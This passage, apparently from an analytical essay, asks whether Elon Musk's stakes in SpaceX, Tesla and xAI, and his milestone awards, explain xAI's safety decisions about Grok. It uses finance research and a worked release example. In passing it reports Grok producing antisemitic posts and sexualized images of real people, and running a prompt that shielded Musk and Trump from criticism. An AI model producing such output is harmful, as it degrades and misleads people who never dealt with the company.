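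Larcker and colleagues argue that the incentive is strongest near a target and may collapse when the executive no longer expects to reach it. For Musk to reach the lowest target, Tesla's market value would have had to rise 23% from its December 4 level and average that higher value over six months. The incentive to release a particular version of Grok early is therefore weak for now, but it could become stronger if Tesla came close to a target.

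### Are owners with concentrated wealth more careful?

An owner with most of their money in one company has good reason to avoid large losses there. Faccio, Marchica and Mura (2011), in *Large Shareholder Diversification and Corporate Risk-Taking*, tested this on 46,691 European companies, most of them private. The largest shareholder controlled about 64% of the votes on average and could usually decide how much risk to take. Faccio and colleagues measured risk by how much a company's return on assets varied over at least five years.

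Companies took more risk when their largest shareholder owned stakes in more businesses. Profits varied more under an owner at the 75th percentile of diversification than under one at the 25th, by about 8% of the average variation. Cautious owners might choose safer companies, so Faccio and colleagues also looked at 84 companies that passed to an heir. The heirs were on average less diversified than their predecessors, and the companies' profits became steadier. Profits at similar companies without a succession did not become steadier.

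They also studied 2,185 owners who made large acquisitions. After an acquisition, the standard deviation of returns at the owner's other companies rose from 5.0 to 5.5 percentage points. Starting or buying a company can therefore make owners more willing to take risks with companies they already own.

To calculate one of its measures of diversification, the study squares the fraction of an owner's wealth in each company, adds the squares and subtracts the total from 1. An owner with everything in one company scores 0, and one with many small holdings scores close to 1. Musk has 69% of his combined holdings in SpaceX and 31% in Tesla, so he scores 0.43. The median in the main European sample is 0.33, so he is slightly more diversified than a typical controlling owner. The comparison is rough because the study used book values instead of market prices, and because this calculation omits Musk's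 smaller companies, which would raise his score a little.

The score also assumes that SpaceX and Tesla are separate risks. Both depend on Musk's reputation and on investors' enthusiasm for AI, so a scandal could hurt them together. Their shares do not always move together, though. On the morning the merger talks ended, Tesla fell more than 8% in early trading while SpaceX rose about 2% before the market opened, ABC News reported. SpaceX then opened lower too. These moves are a poor guide to how a Grok scandal would affect the shares, because the merger news concerned the price one company might pay for the other.

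If Musk sold much of his stock but kept his votes, he would have less reason to be careful. In *Large shareholder diversification, corporate risk taking*, Bauguess, Slovin and Sushka studied companies that introduced shares with different voting rights, which let large owners sell stock without losing control. When insiders sold large amounts, the companies increased their capital spending. Musk could also sell stock and keep control at SpaceX, but by the summer of 2026 he had not sold a significant number of shares.

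These results concern financial risk. An owner who is careful with a company's profits may still neglect a danger to other people if it is unlikely to cost the company money.

### Money from sister companies

Money from an owner's other businesses can let a company avoid lenders and investors who might demand better management. In Indian business groups, for example, loans between sister companies typically go to the financially weaker ones. SpaceX's $2 billion investment in xAI in 2025 might have had this effect, but outside investors invested about nine times as much that year.

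Those investors could have demanded stricter safeguards, but there is no public sign that they did. The $20 billion round of January 2026 closed while people were using Grok to undress strangers in photos. Outside pressure on xAI over safety was already weak, so SpaceX and Tesla could not have reduced it much. The argument that Musk's linked wealth explains xAI's safety decisions is stronger after February 2026, when SpaceX took over xAI's costs and debts.

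Extra money can also make a company safer. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) found that injury rates rose when companies had more debt or lost cash flow, and fell when they gained cash. xAI was losing money and borrowing at 12.5% in 2025, so these results suggest that support from SpaceX could have helped it pay for safety work.

Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2025) separate the effects of cash and demand on safety in American metal mines. When metal prices rose, injuries and safety violations increased substantially, because time spent on safety meant giving up production that was now worth more. When mines received more cash without a rise in prices, injuries fell. In 2025, xAI received money from SpaceX and was also racing for users. By analogy, the money should have helped safety at xAI, while the race should have hurt it.

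The comparison with mining has limits. Injured miners are employees of the mine, which usually has to compensate them, whereas a woman whose photo Grok alters may never have dealt with xAI.

### An early release, with numbers

Suppose xAI can either release a new version of Grok now or test it for three more months. Musk's holdings below are rounded from the December figures, and the other numbers are invented.

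- Releasing early adds $2 billion to the value of the AI business.
- It also adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a scandal that would cost the AI business $10 billion.
- Musk owns 39% of the AI business in every case.
- A 1% fall in the value of the rest of SpaceX costs him $5.85 billion, and a 1% fall in Tesla costs him $2.9 billion.
- The award, in the case that includes one, is worth $6 billion to him, about the same as the first part of his 2025 Tesla award.

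| Case | Musk's expected gain | Musk's expected loss | Result of releasing early |
|---|---|---|---|
| He owns only a stake in xAI | $780 million | $390 million | +$390 million |
| A scandal would also lower the rest of SpaceX and Tesla by 1% | $780 million | $1,265 million | −$485 million |
| The same, but an early release adds 10 points to his chance of earning the award | $1,380 million | $1,265 million | +$115 million |
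| No award, but an early release raises the rest of SpaceX and Tesla by 0.2% | $2,530 million | $1,265 million | +$1,265 million |

If Musk's only stake were in xAI, he would profit from releasing early. If a scandal could also hurt SpaceX and Tesla, he would do better to wait, because a tenth of the extra $8.75 billion loss is $875 million. In this case, his linked wealth makes him more careful.

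The award reverses that result only because the example assumes that an early release greatly improves his chance of earning it. If the release added one percentage point instead of ten, the increase would be worth only $60 million and he would still wait. An award can also encourage caution. If Musk were almost certain to earn it and a scandal would cut his chance by 50 points, that risk would add $300 million to his expected loss.

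Musk's other companies make him less careful if their investors welcome speed. If an early release has a 10% chance of lowering the value of Tesla and the rest of SpaceX by 1%, it needs to raise their value by only 0.1% to offset that risk. Share prices often move by more than that in a few minutes, so neither Musk nor anyone else could reliably tell whether his holdings in these companies gave him a financial reason to delay a release.

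A scandal would probably cost Musk less than in the example. The Defense Department gave xAI a contract six days after Grok's antisemitic posts, and Grok's downloads rose during the image scandal. If the scandal cost the AI business only $1 billion and did not hurt his other companies, Musk's expected loss would be $39 million, and he would have little financial reason to wait.

None of these figures includes harm to the public. Suppose the scandal did $50 billion of damage to people who own no shares. The expected cost to them would be $5 billion, more than the $2 billion gain to the AI business, but Musk's own expected gain or loss would stay the same unless courts or regulators made his companies pay. Owners of a single company face the same gap between their own losses and everyone else's.

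Musk could therefore lose money as well as gain it from a faster release or one with looser safeguards. He has hundreds of billions of dollars to lose if a scandal frightens investors, but much less financial reason to worry about harm that investors ignore. Whether he profits overall depends on the particular release.

### xAI under three forms of ownership

| Form of ownership | Problems | Steps towards safety |
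|---|---|---|
| Private company, March 2023 to February 2026 | Faulty prompts, antisemitic posts, a late safety report for Grok 4, sexualized images | Published a safety framework and restricted image editing |
| Part of private SpaceX, February to June 2026 | Former employees complained that xAI neglected safety | Described Grok's legal risks to future shareholders |
| Part of listed SpaceX, from June 2026 | A politician could still make a sexualized image of herself, and SpaceX missed a public hearing | Announced two safety results with Grok 4.7 and signed a voluntary accord |

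xAI's safety record looks better since SpaceX bought the company. In the 27 months between Grok's first release and the sale, Grok caused four prominent scandals: the prompt that shielded Musk and Trump from criticism, the "white genocide" replies, the antisemitic posts and the sexualized images. There seems to have been no new scandal as large as the last two in the ten months since the sale. But if scandals occurred independently at the old average rate, xAI would have about a 23% chance of going ten months without one.

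Problems also take time to become known. Virginia, Oregon and New Mexico sued almost a year after the sexualized images appeared, and complaints about xAI's conduct in 2026 may not emerge until 2027.

Around the time of the sale, California's AI law took effect in January 2026, regulators were investigating Grok, and xAI was recruiting safety staff. Any of these could have made the company more careful without a change of owner.

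Musk's share of any loss at xAI fell from about 49% to 43% when SpaceX bought the company, and has since fallen to 39%. Even if his financial stake drove safety decisions, a change this small would probably not visibly affect them. Comparing decisions before and after the purchase therefore provides little evidence about the effect of his wealth, though it could provide more about disclosure.

Going public could make safety worse. Companies that meet or narrowly beat analysts' profit forecasts have more workplace injuries, possibly because managers under pressure cut safety work that outsiders cannot see. SpaceX now has quarterly expectations to meet, although its shareholders cannot dismiss Musk for missing them.

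### Other explanations

Musk's views on speech explain Grok's most visible failures better than his wealth does. He was already calling politically correct AI dangerous in 2023, when xAI was worth less than 1% of his Tesla holdings. He has also been willing to lose money over speech. In November 2023 he used an obscenity to tell advertisers leaving X to go away, although X got most of its revenue from advertising.

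If Musk's views on speech shaped xAI's rules, the rules would probably be loose on insults and sexual images, but not on help with weapons. That fits the later record fairly well, since Grok 4.7 got better at refusing dangerous requests about biology and hacking, while Grok could still produce sexualized images of real people. His views don't explain why xAI published Grok 4's safety report six weeks late.

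xAI's late start is a better explanation for that. The company began more than seven years after OpenAI and had to catch up, and a young company often builds its product before its procedures. But xAI raised $12 billion in 2024 and could have afforded more than the three safety-training employees Kim counted. Its small safety team was a choice, even if competition encouraged it.

Staff turnover probably contributed to the image scandal. Three senior people responsible for safety or Grok's behavior announced their departures in the month xAI put the image editor on X. Turnover is not a fully separate explanation, though, because safety staff may leave when managers ignore them.

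Regulation more easily explains xAI's later restrictions than its original decisions. xAI updated its safety framework two days before California's law took effect, and it limited image editing while several governments were threatening action. Weak rules in 2025 may have left xAI free to take risks, but its American competitors faced broadly the same rules and usually published more about their tests.

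Musk's financial interests may have strengthened xAI's push for more users. Any founder trying to catch up would likely push for the same thing, so this does not establish that his linked wealth was the reason. On the public evidence, his power helps explain why nobody stopped xAI's safety decisions, but his wealth does little to explain why the company made them.

### When the awards came

xAI gave Musk his first milestone award in November 2025, and SpaceX's followed in 2026. They cannot explain the failures of July 2025. His ordinary shareholding could have influenced those decisions, but he had held such a stake since he founded the company.

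The timing of the image editor is more suggestive, but Musk's award at most slightly strengthened an existing push to loosen xAI's rules on sexual content. xAI opened the editor to everyone on X within weeks of granting the award, and the January funding round took the company past the award's first target, which brought Musk shares worth $2.65 billion. But his existing stake in xAI was worth about $120 billion, so a 2% rise in xAI's value would have brought him about as much. xAI had also begun to loosen the rules by that summer, before the award existed.

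### Does more money matter to Musk?

The $390 million gain in the example's first case is about 0.04% of Musk's holdings in SpaceX and Tesla. For someone with $1 million, the same fraction is about $430. When the merger talks ended, he lost roughly $50 billion on paper at the opening of trading. He would be unlikely to notice the financial effect of releasing one version of Grok early.

Musk's shares give him votes as well as wealth. He seems to value the votes more, since he gave up $2.65 billion of stock for awards with more votes and harder conditions. Wanting control could encourage him to grow his companies quickly even if he didn't want more money.

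If money means little to Musk, it also gives him little reason to be careful. If a gain of $390 million doesn't tempt him, a loss of $485 million won't deter him. His decisions would then depend mostly on his beliefs about speech and AI. This objection therefore weakens both the argument that his wealth compromises xAI's safety decisions and the hope that his large stake will make Grok safer.

### Failures at companies with other owners

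Companies without Musk's network of businesses have also failed on safety, so linked wealth is not necessary for poor safety work, though it could make it worse. In 2025, OpenAI and Google each published a system card late or not at all, and the Future of Life Institute gave no company more than a C+.

Meta is a useful comparison because Mark Zuckerberg controls it but does not run a second giant company. It received a D in the institute's summer 2025 index, the same grade as xAI. This suggests that the links between Musk's companies may add little to the effects of founder control or of other traits Meta and xAI share, though two companies are far too few to settle the question.

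### The freedom to pause

Musk's voting control could also protect safety, because he could pause Grok without fear of being dismissed. xAI stopped Grok from posting text within hours of the antisemitic replies and later restricted image editing, but it took both steps after the harm was public, and neither delayed a new model. Musk's remarks to Cursor's staff suggest he thinks a pause would only help his competitors.
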